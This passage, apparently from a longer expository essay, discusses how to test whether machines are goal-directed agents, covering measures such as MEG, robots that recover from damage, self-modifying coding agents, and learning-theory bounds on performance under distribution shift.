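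The second objection is that the calculation uses only what the system actually does, so it can classify a system as goal-seeking when its behavior fits a goal by luck. For example, a recording of the triangle's ten moves would score as well as a real goal-seeker, but it would continue unchanged if someone took the balloon away. An observer who kept watching after that would soon notice, so the problem is partly too little observation. Still, *Discovering Agents* makes such changes part of the test, whereas *Agents and Devices* leaves them to chance.

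The two approaches therefore treat trained machines differently. Kenton and colleagues don't count a typical frozen policy as an agent, for the same reason they don't count the thermostat with the altered heater. Suppose the rules of Go changed so that the player with less territory won. AlphaGo's network would keep playing for more territory until someone retrained it. The training process would adapt by producing a different policy under the new rules, so Kenton and colleagues count that process as the agent. They consider this inconvenient result an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

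Tom Everitt, who co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, said in an AI Alignment Forum discussion of the paper that a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers, much as a spinal reflex inherits its agency from evolution. He contrasted these with "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. Humans qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. Ryan Carey objected in the same discussion that applying the definition to a physical system requires knowing what counts as its policy, and he doubted that that question has an objectively right answer.

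### A frozen model that learns while it works

Carey's objection matters most for frozen models that learn in context. Kenton and colleagues say that learned policies are not agents "in general", because a frozen policy won't adapt to a change in how its actions influence the world. But some frozen policies do adapt, such as LocoFormer, which changed the robot's gait when a locked knee altered the effects of its motor commands.

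*Scaling to Adapt* (2026), a study of models that predict the results of actions, writes the next state as $s_{t+1}\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)$, where $s_t$ is the current state, $a_t$ is the command, and $\theta$ is a setting that stays fixed within a task but can vary between tasks. A locked knee is a change in $\theta$. In this notation, Kenton and colleagues' question is whether the policy changes when $\theta$ does.

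Whether the robot is an agent depends on what "policy" means. If it means the complete function from everything the robot has observed to its next action, the weights fix that function, so no change in $\theta$ can alter it and the robot isn't an agent. If it means how the robot responds to its present situation once it has had time to learn, the locked knee changes it, and the robot may be an agent.

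The second reading fits *Discovering Agents* better. The mouse learns from repeated trials, and Kenton and colleagues treat what it does afterwards as its decision rule. If we instead described the mouse's brain as a fixed function from its life history to its next move, moving the cheese would not change that function, and the mouse would not count as an agent. If the mouse does pass the test, a frozen model can pass it too, at least for changes that the model can detect and adapt to during a task.

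This makes the test quite easy to pass. Suppose a machine in the mouse's place repeats its last choice if it found cheese and switches if it didn't. When the cheese is usually on the right, the machine goes right 70% of the time. When the cheese is usually on the left, it goes right 30% of the time. If its choices made no difference to where it ended up, it would go each way equally often wherever the cheese was, so it is responding to the effects of its choices. Its whole program fits in one sentence, yet it adapts. The proofs don't cover it, because it doesn't choose optimally.

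A graded notion of adaptation is more informative. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues propose measuring how fast a system adapts, how well, to how many kinds of change, and whether it can take on new goals. They allow for adaptation on different timescales. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve thicker fur. They suggest that language models belong at the highest of Dennett's four levels, agents that learn from others, because people can teach them things in the prompt.

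The one-sentence machine can handle only one kind of change. It is harder to say how far trained networks go beyond this. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Context and Diversity Matter*, distinguish two mechanisms in models that predict their surroundings: recognising an environment and learning one. A model that recognises a familiar environment can use what it learned about it in training. An engineer could get a similar effect by giving a thermostat a second mode for coolers and a sensor to detect which appliance is attached. The thermostat would then adapt, but only to a change the engineer had foreseen. Learning an unfamiliar environment relies less on such preparation, so it is better evidence that the agency belongs to the frozen model and not just to its training. Wang and colleagues found that this learning depends especially on long contexts and varied training environments.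 The walking robot is a stronger case than the two-mode thermostat because its training had not included locked knees, although it had included many different bodies.

The LocoFormer policy receives states and past actions but not its score, so rewriting the scoring formula after training would not change how the robot walks. Kenton and colleagues' procedure tests for a response to changes in the goal itself, and on a strict reading the robot doesn't show one. A language model often does, because a user can give it a new goal in the prompt. A frozen language model can therefore be an agent within a task, but it usually loses what it learned when its context is cleared, unless its harness saves notes.

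### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the verdict with a score. They ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_D\left(\log\pi'(D\mid I_D)-\log\frac1{n_D}\right)\right]$$

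where $\pi$ is the system's policy, $U$ is the goal expressed as a numerical score, $D$ is a decision, $I_D$ is the information available when the system makes it, and $n_D$ is the number of options. The comparison policies $\pi'$ cover every level of success at $U$, and each is as random as its level of success allows. This means that a clumsy goal-seeker can still count as one.

Suppose a mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best comparison policy also does so 80% of the time, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choices is $0.8\ln0.8+0.2\ln0.2=-0.50$. Random guessing gives $\ln\tfrac12=-0.69$. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single two-way choice. A mouse that always goes away from the cheese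 also scores 0.69, since it is unlikely to avoid cheese so reliably by accident.

The researchers also tested MEG in a 4 by 10 grid with a cliff, where wind sometimes blew the system off course. The score fell as they made the policy more random, and also when they made the task easier. The best policy scored 37.8 with one goal square but 16.8 with three, because more policies do well on an easy task, so success is weaker evidence that the system is pursuing the goal. When they let the program search for whichever goal best explained the behaviour, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The best policy kept heading for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the official one predicted its behaviour better.

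MEG doesn't require a policy to change, so a frozen policy can score highly. It also avoids a problem with the procedure in *Discovering Agents*, which needs someone to label in advance which variables describe lasting features of the world and which describe single events. MacDermott and colleagues show that the procedure finds an agent in the mouse example when the variables are labelled but not when they aren't, even though the two diagrams represent essentially the same situation.

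MacDermott and colleagues' measure has the same weakness Kenton and colleagues found in the earlier one, because it covers only the conditions in which researchers observe the system. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves lead them to different parts of a grid. MacDermott and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by checking whether the same goal still predicts the system's behaviour after someone changes its circumstances. Researchers could make such a change by damaging a robot.

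Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, define agency without reference to goals. They require that the system's state doesn't fully determine its actions, that its actions affect what happens next, and that predicting outcomes from causes is easier or harder than predicting causes from outcomes. They report that frozen policies controlling a simulated running robot show this asymmetry, while a double pendulum shows almost none. On their account, current AI systems are agents but not intelligent, because intelligence also requires a system to monitor and adapt its own learning. The first condition oddly implies that a chess program that always plays the best move in a given position is not an agent, but could become one by sometimes choosing moves at random.

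### Whether the answer depends on the observer

The tests give different results partly because they rest on different choices about what to observe and what to count as a change. Abel and colleagues argue that every test requires such choices. They divide Barandiaran's conditions for agency into four, treating having a goal and adapting in pursuit of it as separate conditions, and argue that each depends on a reference frame.

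Individuality depends on where the observer draws the boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on how the person is using it. For a neural network, the boundary could enclose the whole network or only its last few layers, and this choice can even change which policy is best.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer includes. If a diagram leaves out the real goal, their procedure instead labels whatever leads directly to that goal as the goal. For example, an observer who leaves out the walking robot's scoring formula may find that the policy adapts to pursue movement as its goal.

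Goals are the hardest case because any behaviour fits some goal. A thermostat stuck at 20 degrees fits the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. A goal that scores every outcome zero fits any behaviour, because no action can then be a mistake. *General agents contain world models* (2025) notes that even a policy of acting at random matches some set of beliefs and some goal. Researchers need a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals, to decide which goals to take seriously.

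The argument about adaptation closely resembles the one about frozen models. A policy that gives different actions in different states is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if one looks at the function as a whole, which always gives the same output for the same input.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. In their view, a score like MEG shows only how well a chosen model fits a system. Some of their objections concern special cases, such as a mouse searching for cheese in a grid that has none, which gets the same score of zero as a mouse wandering about. This objection is less damaging than it seems, because MacDermott and colleagues present MEG as a measure of evidence and say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goals.

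Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, anything yellow, or relief from hunger. In an ordinary grid, all of these goals predict the same movements, so watching the mouse won't show which one it has. Changing the grid, for instance by adding a yellow object that isn't cheese, can rule some out, but there are always finer distinctions to test. Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that when two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the calculations soon become intractable.

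*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that purely behavioural tests are circular, because they end up treating behaviour as if it were agency and can't exclude mimicry. Looking inside the system might avoid this problem, but internal evidence is also hard to interpret. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from the weights which task a network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They infer that networks don't store goals in a recognisable form, but an experiment this small, using only raw weights, can't establish that for large models.

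Whether a system is an agent can depend on a frame of reference without being arbitrary. A train's speed also depends on a frame, but it has a definite value once someone specifies "relative to the track". The theory of agency is somewhat less precise than this comparison suggests. Physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames, while Abel and colleagues offer neither a mathematical definition of an agent's frame nor a method for choosing one. Researchers can already state their frame and check whether their answer stays the same after a reasonable change to it.

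Under this check, the 0.87 probability of "agent" for the triangle's ten moves to the right turns out to depend on how each description allowed for mistakes. If neither description allows mistakes, each gives the ten moves a likelihood of $\tfrac14$, and the probability drops to 0.5. For the route with a bend, the device description needs the right rule in three contexts, which has a likelihood of $\tfrac1{64}$, so the probability drops only from 0.994 to 0.94. In this example, the choice of frame matters less when the system has to reach the same place by different kinds of move than when its behaviour is simple.

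The purpose of the question can also narrow the choice of frame. Someone asking why a robot favours speed over safety should include the training process, because training produced the preference. Someone who has to work beside the robot needs to know what the frozen policy will do when a joint jams, not whether anyone could have retrained it. For that person, a frozen policy that adapts within seconds counts as an agent, but AlphaGo's network does not, because it needs retraining when the rules change.

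## Experiments on machines that recover from damage

Damaging a machine changes what its actions do, so it is a practical way to test whether the machine adapts. Engineers have mostly run such experiments because they want robots to keep working where nobody can fix them. The results are also relevant to whether these machines are agents, but how relevant depends largely on which parts of a recovery the machine worked out and which parts people supplied.

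The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built an early example, the homeostat, in 1948. *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) describes four linked units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sends the others a current that grows as its magnet moves away from the centre, and these currents move the magnets. Depending on the settings of the links, the magnets either return to the centre after a nudge or swing further and further out. When a magnet gets about 45 degrees off centre, a switch in its unit steps to the next of 25 settings, whose values Ashby took from a table of random numbers. Together the four switches offer $25^4 = 390{,}625$ combinations, and they stop stepping once the magnets settle.

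Ashby then reversed a connection in one unit, so the current that had pulled the magnet back now pushed it away. The first new setting the machine tried happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before a fourth worked. He also joined two magnets with a glass fibre, a complication he hadn't thought of when he built the machine, and the homeostat found a setting that kept it stable. When he removed the fibre, the magnets became unstable, so the new setting had depended on it.

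The switches step to new settings without any information about which will work. This is fine for four units but becomes too slow as units are added. Suppose each of $n$ units has an even chance of landing on a suitable setting on each try, and all of them must be right at once. The expected number of tries is then $2^n$, which is 16 for four units and more than a million for twenty. A robot that has to learn to walk again therefore needs a better way to choose what to try.

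### A robot that models its own body

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson of Cornell University moved most of the search into simulation. Their robot had four legs, eight motorised joints, an angle sensor for each joint and two sensors for the tilt of its body. It started without a description of how its parts fitted together.

The robot first makes a random movement and records how its body tilts. Its program then builds 15 candidate models of the body, each a flat arrangement of eight limbs, and adjusts them until they roughly reproduce the recorded tilt. Many different bodies could produce the same tilt, so the program looks for a second movement for which the models' predictions differ as much as possible. Suppose three of the models predict tilts of 5, 5 and 6 degrees for one movement and −10, 3 and 15 degrees for another. The movement with similar predictions would reveal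 little about which model is right. If the robot makes the other movement and tilts by 14 degrees, the models that predicted −10 and 3 degrees are clearly wrong.

The robot goes through this cycle 16 times. Its program then takes the most accurate model, searches in simulation for a gait that moves the model forward, and runs that gait on the real legs.

Bongard and his colleagues compared this method with two simpler ones. In one, the robot made 16 random movements and then built its models from all the data at once. In the other, it alternated between moving and modelling but chose its movements at random. They ran each of the three variants 30 times before damage and 30 times after, always with 16 physical movements and about 250,000 simulations. The robot that chose the movements for which its models' predictions differed most found the correct layout of its body more often, and its models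 were more accurate on average. Alternating between moving and modelling didn't help by itself, so the improvement came from choosing informative movements.

The robot cannot directly check whether its models are right, but disagreement among them gives some indication. Across the 30 undamaged runs, this disagreement had a correlation of 0.425 with the models' actual error. The researchers therefore took the run whose models agreed most and used its best model to plan 30 gaits. These gaits consistently moved the real robot forward, though not always as far as the model predicted, while 30 random movements did not consistently move it forward.

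The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. The tilt readings no longer matched the robot's predictions, so the modelling started again. The robot produced a model with one shorter leg and a new gait to suit it. But after the damage, the designers held constant the layout that the robot had already inferred and allowed only the sizes of the limbs to change. This made the step much easier, because the damage was a change in limb size. Under the same restriction, the robot couldn't have represented a leg refitted in the wrong place. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a robot can work out its body from scratch than that it can diagnose any damage it suffers.

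### Finding a new gait without finding the fault

Cully and colleagues' six-legged robot recovers without diagnosing which part is broken. It measures how fast it walks and draws on a map of about 13,000 gaits that it prepared in simulation.

In *Press material for "Robots that can adapt like animals"*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2015) put the number of possible gaits at $10^{47}$. To build the map of gaits, a program repeatedly generates a gait, simulates it on an intact robot, and files it by how much of the time each foot touches the ground. Each of the six feet has five levels, which makes $5^6 = 15{,}625$ slots, and each slot keeps only the fastest gait found so far. Filling one map took 20 million simulated trials and about two weeks on one computer. The researchers expected the slot in which no foot ever touches the ground to stay empty, but the search found a gait in which the robot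 flipped onto its back and crawled on its elbows.

After damage, the robot begins with the gait that the map predicts will be fastest. It then updates its predictions with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates unknown values from similar known ones and keeps track of how uncertain each estimate is. Ignoring measurement noise, the first update is

$$\mu_1(x)=\mu_0(x)+\rho(x,x_1)\,\bigl[z_1-\mu_0(x_1)\bigr]$$

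where $\mu_0(x)$ is the speed the map predicts for gait $x$, $x_1$ is the gait the robot tried, $z_1$ is the speed it measured, and $\rho$ is the similarity of the two gaits, from 0 to 1.

Suppose the map predicts 0.30 metres per second for gait A, 0.28 for a similar gait B, and 0.25 for a very different gait C. The robot tries A and reaches only 0.05, which is 0.25 below the prediction. If B has a similarity of 0.8 to A, its prediction drops by 0.20 to 0.08. If C has a similarity of 0.1, its prediction drops only to 0.225. One failure has therefore sharply lowered the predictions for all the gaits most similar to A, and the robot tries C next. The rule for choosing a gait also somewhat favours those with uncertain predictions, so that the robot doesn't try only gaits similar to the ones it already knows.

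The robot stops searching when it has measured a speed greater than 90% of the best speed it still predicts for any gait. If gait C reaches 0.22 and no other gait in the map now has a higher predicted speed, the threshold is 0.198 and the search ends. The threshold falls as the predictions fall, so a badly damaged robot accepts a slower gait. The robot can also stop too early if the map wrongly predicts a low speed for a gait that would suit the damage well.

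Cully and colleagues tested six conditions with eight separately built maps and five runs per map, for a total of 240 main experiments. The table shows median speeds after adaptation alongside the speed of a standard hand-designed gait that doesn't adapt.

| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | After adaptation (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
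| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The method's gaits were faster than the standard one even on an undamaged robot, so the comparison slightly overstates how well the method recovers from damage. But they were only about a third faster on the undamaged robot, and three to seven times as fast after damage. With one leg missing, the robot kept about two thirds of its undamaged speed. Across the four kinds of damage, it took a median of 66 seconds and 8 trials to find a new gait, and most runs took between 24 and 134 seconds.

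The map accounts for most of this success. When the researchers applied the same kind of search directly to the 36 numbers that define a gait, it found no working gait. The results were similar when they organised the map by six features chosen at random from a list of 63, which suggests that the success didn't depend on a lucky choice of features.

They also damaged a robotic arm with eight joints, which had to drop a ball into a bin. They tried 14 conditions, in which one or more joints stuck at 45 degrees or were always 45 degrees off. They tested each condition with 15 maps, for a total of 210 runs. The arm usually got within 5 centimetres of the centre of the bin in under 30 seconds and fewer than ten trials.

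The designers supplied the simulator, the 36 numbers, the features that organise the map, the measure of success and the stopping rule, but no plan for any particular injury. The simulator that built the map contained no damage. The method assumes that some gait in the map still works. It can also deal with problems other than damage. A well-tested gait once failed because the university had waxed the floor. The researchers started the adaptation program, and the robot was walking again within a few minutes.

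Short trials have a weakness, because a gait that looks good for a moment may not last, and a bad attempt can leave the robot in a worse position for the next one. Kim (2026), in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, studied this with a simulated six-legged robot that nobody sets upright between trials. The method learns in advance how well each gait holds up when the robot repeats it, then chooses cautiously. Kim scored gaits by

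$$q=(s\,p\,e\,u)^{1/4}$$

where $s$, $p$, $e$ and $u$ rate speed, straightness, energy use and stability from 0 to 1, relative to an intact robot. A gait that is perfect except for a stability of 0.1 scores 0.56.

Across 108 tasks with amputated, fractured or locked legs, Kim's method finished 0.106 higher on this scale than a search modelled on Cully's, and its rate of near-total failure was 27.8 percentage points lower. It finished only 0.086 higher than a robot that kept its default gait, so the search did slightly worse than not adapting at all. Kim gave the search 24 gaits instead of 13,000 and limited trials to 1.5 seconds, so this doesn't overturn the original result. It suggests that trial and error is much less reliable with few options and little time to judge them. Scores also stayed low after amputations and fractures.

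### Controllers that adapt while walking

In a newer approach, engineers train one neural network on many conditions and rely on it to adjust as the robot walks, without a separate search after damage. According to *FT-WBC* (2026), a study of robots with both legs and an arm, early controllers handled a small set of faults, later ones handled a wider set that designers still chose in advance, and the most recent are meant to handle failures outside their training.

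*Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) describes a controller that learned in simulation to cope when a joint suddenly loses power. The controller estimates whether a joint has failed from a short history of the robot's movements, and the researchers tested it on Kyon, a real 68-kilogram four-legged robot. The controller is useful, but its designers foresaw the fault and trained it to cope, much as a thermostat's designers might add a second mode for coolers.

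LocoFormer provides a better test, since it was tested on damage that its training had not included. Liu and colleagues trained it on about 100,000 randomly generated robots, using 500 times the computing power needed to train a controller for one robot. They then ran it in simulation on models of ten real robots that were not in its training, with 1,000 environments for each. The score was the distance covered towards a goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. LocoFormer averaged 0.96 immediately and 0.98 after five seconds of practice, compared with 0.99 for controllers trained on each robot. A controller that received each robot's measurements but had a short memory averaged 0.78.

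Memory seems to matter a great deal for recovery. Most walking controllers use a few tenths of a second of history, whereas a six-layer version of LocoFormer can use up to 896 time steps, or about 18 seconds. A real robot walking on two legs with no ankle motors fell on its first attempt. The record of the fall stayed in memory, and the robot walked steadily on its third attempt.

The four-legged robot with the locked knee took two or three seconds to start walking on three legs. When the researchers cut off its lower legs, it stepped uselessly on the spot before it began to make large swings from the thigh. They say in one place that this took 7 to 8 seconds and in another that it took tens of seconds. A wheeled robot began to walk when they locked its wheels and went back to rolling when they unlocked them.

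These damage cases are demonstrations on particular robots, so they show what the controller can do but not how often it succeeds. Cully and colleagues give much better evidence of reliability because they did 40 runs per condition. LocoFormer's advantage is that it needs no map of each robot and adapts without stopping to run separate experiments.

### Robots that replace their own parts

All of these robots compensate for damage without repairing the broken part. *Robot Metabolism*, by Wyder, Lipson and colleagues, describes robots that can replace a part. They are built from bars that are 28 centimetres long, can extend to 43 centimetres, and have a magnetic connector at each end. Six bars can form a tetrahedron, and a seventh, hanging from one corner, serves as a walking stick.

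In the main repair experiment, the walking stick simulated a bar with a dead battery. The tetrahedron crawled to a spare bar, toppled over twice to get into position, and latched onto it after about three minutes. The walking stick then pulled in its magnets, dropped off and rolled away down the slope. The tetrahedron was walking with the spare after about six minutes. In other tests, robots crawled off a 30-centimetre ledge, broke apart on landing and sometimes reassembled themselves. Several attempts failed, some because bars rolled out of reach.

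A person at a keyboard controlled the robots in every physical experiment, by commanding individual bars or starting prepared sequences of movements. This fits the researchers' definition of robot metabolism, which rules out outside physical help but not outside control. Controlling the robots was hard even for a person. While learning to fold a flat structure into a tetrahedron, the operator and the rest of the team made 37 attempts and kept adjusting the surroundings. After the last adjustment, the first success came on the sixth try. These experiments show that a robot's body can allow self-repair, but people decided how to carry it out.

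Robots made of sturdier modules need even more human help with repairs. *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025) describes agile robots whose legs each have their own battery, motor, sensors and computer. People bolt the legs together, so a person would also have to replace a broken one.

### Programs that rewrite their own code

Software can replace its parts more easily than a robot can. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that edits its own program. Its name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so this system tries each change and measures the result.

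The system starts with one coding agent, made of a frozen language model and a simple harness with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent examines records of its own test results, proposes an improvement and edits its harness to make it. The new version then takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

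After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, compared with 20% for the original. In a separate run on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included more precise editing tools and a routine that makes several attempts and picks the best. They also helped a model other than the one they were developed with, as the harness evolved on SWE-bench raised a newer model's score there from 19% to 59.5%.

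Some edits damage the agent. If a new version can no longer edit code, the system discards it and continues from another one in the archive. The system thus recovers by keeping backups, not by repairing the damage or compensating for it. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always continued from the latest working version, one poor edit made later progress harder. Progress soon slowed when they kept the archive but had the original agent make every edit.

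The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change its model's weights, the coding tests, the archive or the rule for choosing which agent to modify. Its procedure for proposing improvements is also fixed, but *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can edit that procedure. The new system's score for predicting whether a conference would accept a paper rose from 0 to 0.71, compared with 0.63 for an existing program designed by people. Part of this gain came from formatting, because the first version scored zero for giving answers in the wrong format. On designing reward formulas for a simulated robot, the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. A version of the older system that people had customised for the two tasks scored 0.59 and 0.348. The differences were not statistically significant, so the new system roughly matched the customised one without needing human customisation.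 The weights and the scoring stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing agents in the main experiments.

### Whether recovery makes a machine an agent

Self-repair is poor evidence of agency by itself. It matters more whether the machine's recovery depends on what its actions turn out to achieve.

Some plastics contain tiny capsules of liquid resin. A crack breaks the capsules, and the resin flows into the gap and hardens. If cold weather stopped the resin from hardening, the plastic would still release it in the same way. A disk array, a group of disks that can survive the loss of one, is more sophisticated but similar in this respect. Suppose two disks hold 1011 and 0110. A third holds 1101, which has a 1 wherever the first two differ. If the first disk fails, the array compares the other two in the same way, gets 1011 and writes it to a replacement. This restores the lost data perfectly,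 whereas a limping robot's leg stays damaged.

If a fault inverts every digit that the array writes to the new disk, the array still sends 1011 and the disk stores 0100. A well-designed array may detect the error and raise an alarm, but it won't start sending 0100 so that the disk stores 1011. Its rule depends on which disk failed and not on the effect of its writing, so it fails the test in *Discovering Agents*, which is whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

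Ashby made much the same point with an automatic pilot. If someone connects an aeroplane's ailerons in reverse, an ordinary autopilot responds to a small roll by making it worse, and never corrects itself. A homeostat in its place would change its settings until the plane levelled out. The homeostat therefore passes the test that a thermostat fails, though only by trying settings at random.

Removing a leg suits this test because it permanently changes how the robot's commands move its body. Bongard's robot and Cully's both respond with a different gait. They find it far more efficiently than the homeostat would, because they use earlier results to choose what to try next. They therefore have a good claim to be agents in the sense of Kenton and colleagues, although that paper's proofs assume perfect adaptation and Cully's robot stops at 90%.

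Cully's robot also follows a fixed rule. It tries the most promising gait, updates its predictions and stops when the result is good enough. Unlike the disk array's rule, this one takes measured speed as an input, so the same injury would lead to a different gait on a floor where different movements worked.

Unlike LocoFormer, which never receives its score, Cully's robot can also respond to a change in what counts as success, because its search uses whatever measure engineers supply. In the arm's map, poses scored higher when the joints had similar angles, but after damage the search scored poses by how close they brought the arm to the bin. People chose both measures, so philosophers who require an agent's goals to come from its own need to survive would still not count these machines as agents.

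In the robots that replace their own parts, a bar that detaches when its battery runs low is following a fixed rule, and the rest of the recovery depended on a person at a keyboard. If a command had moved a bar the wrong way, the operator would have adapted, but the robot would not have. The robot therefore passes the test only in combination with its operator.

It is harder to say whether the Darwin Gödel Machine is an agent. If its designers changed the coding test, later versions of its program would change too, so the system as a whole adapts. But much of that adaptation comes from a cycle of testing and selection that people designed, so the system resembles a training process. Unlike the networks in ordinary training, however, the coding agents examine their own results and decide what to change. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of such work, includes a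 program called Live-SWE-Agent that modifies its own tools while working on a task. There is a stronger case for calling that program an agent in its own right, because it can adapt without an outside process selecting its successor.

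## What theory says about performance on unfamiliar cases

LocoFormer coped with a locked knee that its training had not included, but that doesn't guarantee it would cope with a bent leg or deep gravel. Researchers in learning theory, the mathematical study of what systems can learn from examples, study when such guarantees are possible. They have good guarantees for new cases that resemble the training cases, but those for unfamiliar cases are weaker and rest on assumptions that are hard to check.

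### Why ordinary guarantees lapse

A rule's expected error is the share of cases it would get wrong, on average, if the cases all came from one fixed distribution. Nobody can observe this directly. Training error, the share of training examples the rule gets wrong, is usually too low an estimate because training fitted the rule to those examples. Engineers therefore also measure test error on examples they held back. The gap between training and test error shows how much of the rule's apparent skill came from fitting the training examples.

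Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, give a simple limit on how far expected error can exceed training error. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(h)\le \hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

where $R(h)$ is the expected error of rule $h$, $\hat R(h)$ is its training error, $n$ is the number of training examples, and $P(h)$ is a weight that someone gave the rule before seeing any data. If the weight halves with every bit needed to describe a rule, a 1,000-bit rule has a weight of $2^{-1000}$. For $\delta=0.05$, the last term is then 0.19 with 10,000 examples and 0.06 with 100,000. Testing a finished model on held-back examples is easier, because there is only one rule to consider and its weight can be 1. With 10,000 test examples the term is 0.012, so a model with a test error of 2% very probably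 has an expected error below 3.2%.

All of this assumes that the examples are independent draws from the distribution on which the rule will be used. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains that the underlying inequality, which limits how far a sample average can differ from the true average, doesn't hold when the two averages come from different distributions. For example, polling more people in one town improves the estimate for that town but not for the next one. Likewise, more test pictures from Beery's familiar camera sites wouldn't have revealed the classifier's higher error at unfamiliar ones.

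### A bound for a changed distribution

To say anything about the new distribution, theorists need a measure of how it differs from the old one. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, provide one for rules that choose between two labels. They call the training distribution the source, $S$, and the new one the target, $T$, and prove that

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d(S,T)+\lambda$$

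Here $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ are the rule's errors on the source and target. Half the distance $d$ is the largest possible change, from source to target, in how often any two available rules disagree. The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of source and target errors that any single available rule can achieve.

Suppose a trained rule has a source error of 0.02, half the distance is 0.30, and $\lambda$ is 0.01 because the best joint rule is wrong in 0.5% of cases on each distribution. Whenever the two rules disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree in at most 2.5% of source cases. Their disagreement rate on the target can be at most 30 percentage points higher, or 32.5%. The best joint rule is wrong in 0.5% of target cases, so the trained rule is wrong in at most 33%.

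This is true but not very informative. The trained rule might get 2% or 33% of target cases wrong, while random guessing would get 50% wrong. The distance depends on the pair of rules whose rate of disagreement changes most, even if neither closely resembles the trained rule. A flexible system has many possible rules, so the largest change can be very large.

The distance also grows quickly. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate it by looking for a classifier that can tell source cases from target cases. If the best classifier of the relevant kind is right 65% of the time, half the distance is 0.30, so the bound can permit 33% error even when the distributions are fairly hard to tell apart. Estimating the distance from samples adds a further term. For rules that can label some set of 1,000 cases in every possible way, but no larger set, this term is about 0.68 even with a million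 unlabelled cases from each distribution. That alone exceeds the error rate of guessing, and the term would be larger still for large neural networks, which are far more flexible.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that a small distance isn't enough either. Suppose two people receive the same mix of email, including 20% newsletters, but only one considers newsletters spam. The distance is zero, but every rule must be wrong about each newsletter for one of the two people, so $\lambda$ is 0.20. A filter that is perfect for the first person gets 20% of the second person's email wrong, which is the most the bound allows. Measuring $\lambda$ requires labelled cases from the target, and anyone who has enough of those can test the rule on them directly.

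### No free lunch

The computer scientist David Wolpert proved in the 1990s that every learner gets 50% of unseen cases right on average across all possible ways of assigning two labels. This result is one of the best-known no-free-lunch theorems.

Averaged over all possible labellings, a learner that looks for patterns does no better on unseen cases than one that ignores them. Suppose there are four cases, each with one of two labels, which gives 16 possible labellings. If a learner has seen the labels of three cases, exactly two of the 16 labellings fit what it saw, and they give opposite labels to the fourth case. Any guess is right under one and wrong under the other, so the average error is 50%. With ten possible labels, the average error is 90%.

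The no free lunch theorem doesn't rule out a general-purpose learning algorithm, although people often use it to argue this, according to *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011). The theorem gives equal weight to every possible labelling of the data, and almost all labellings are patternless. At most one in about 500,000 can be described by a program even 20 bits shorter than a plain list of the labels. Goldblum and colleagues found that real datasets, by contrast, are highly compressible, and that quite different datasets share this simplicity. They rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as flight delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for image recognition. The networks learned the data well enough for the researchers to prove useful limits on the networks' error.

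The theorem implies that a learner needs assumptions that suit its world. Cully's six-legged robot assumes that similar gaits have similar speeds. If their speeds were unrelated, the robot could not use a failed gait to choose which one to try next. But even in a simple world, a learner may fail on unfamiliar cases. Goldblum and colleagues' limits apply only to new cases from the same distribution as the training data, and several simple rules may fit that data but disagree on other cases.

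### Models that differ only where nobody tested them

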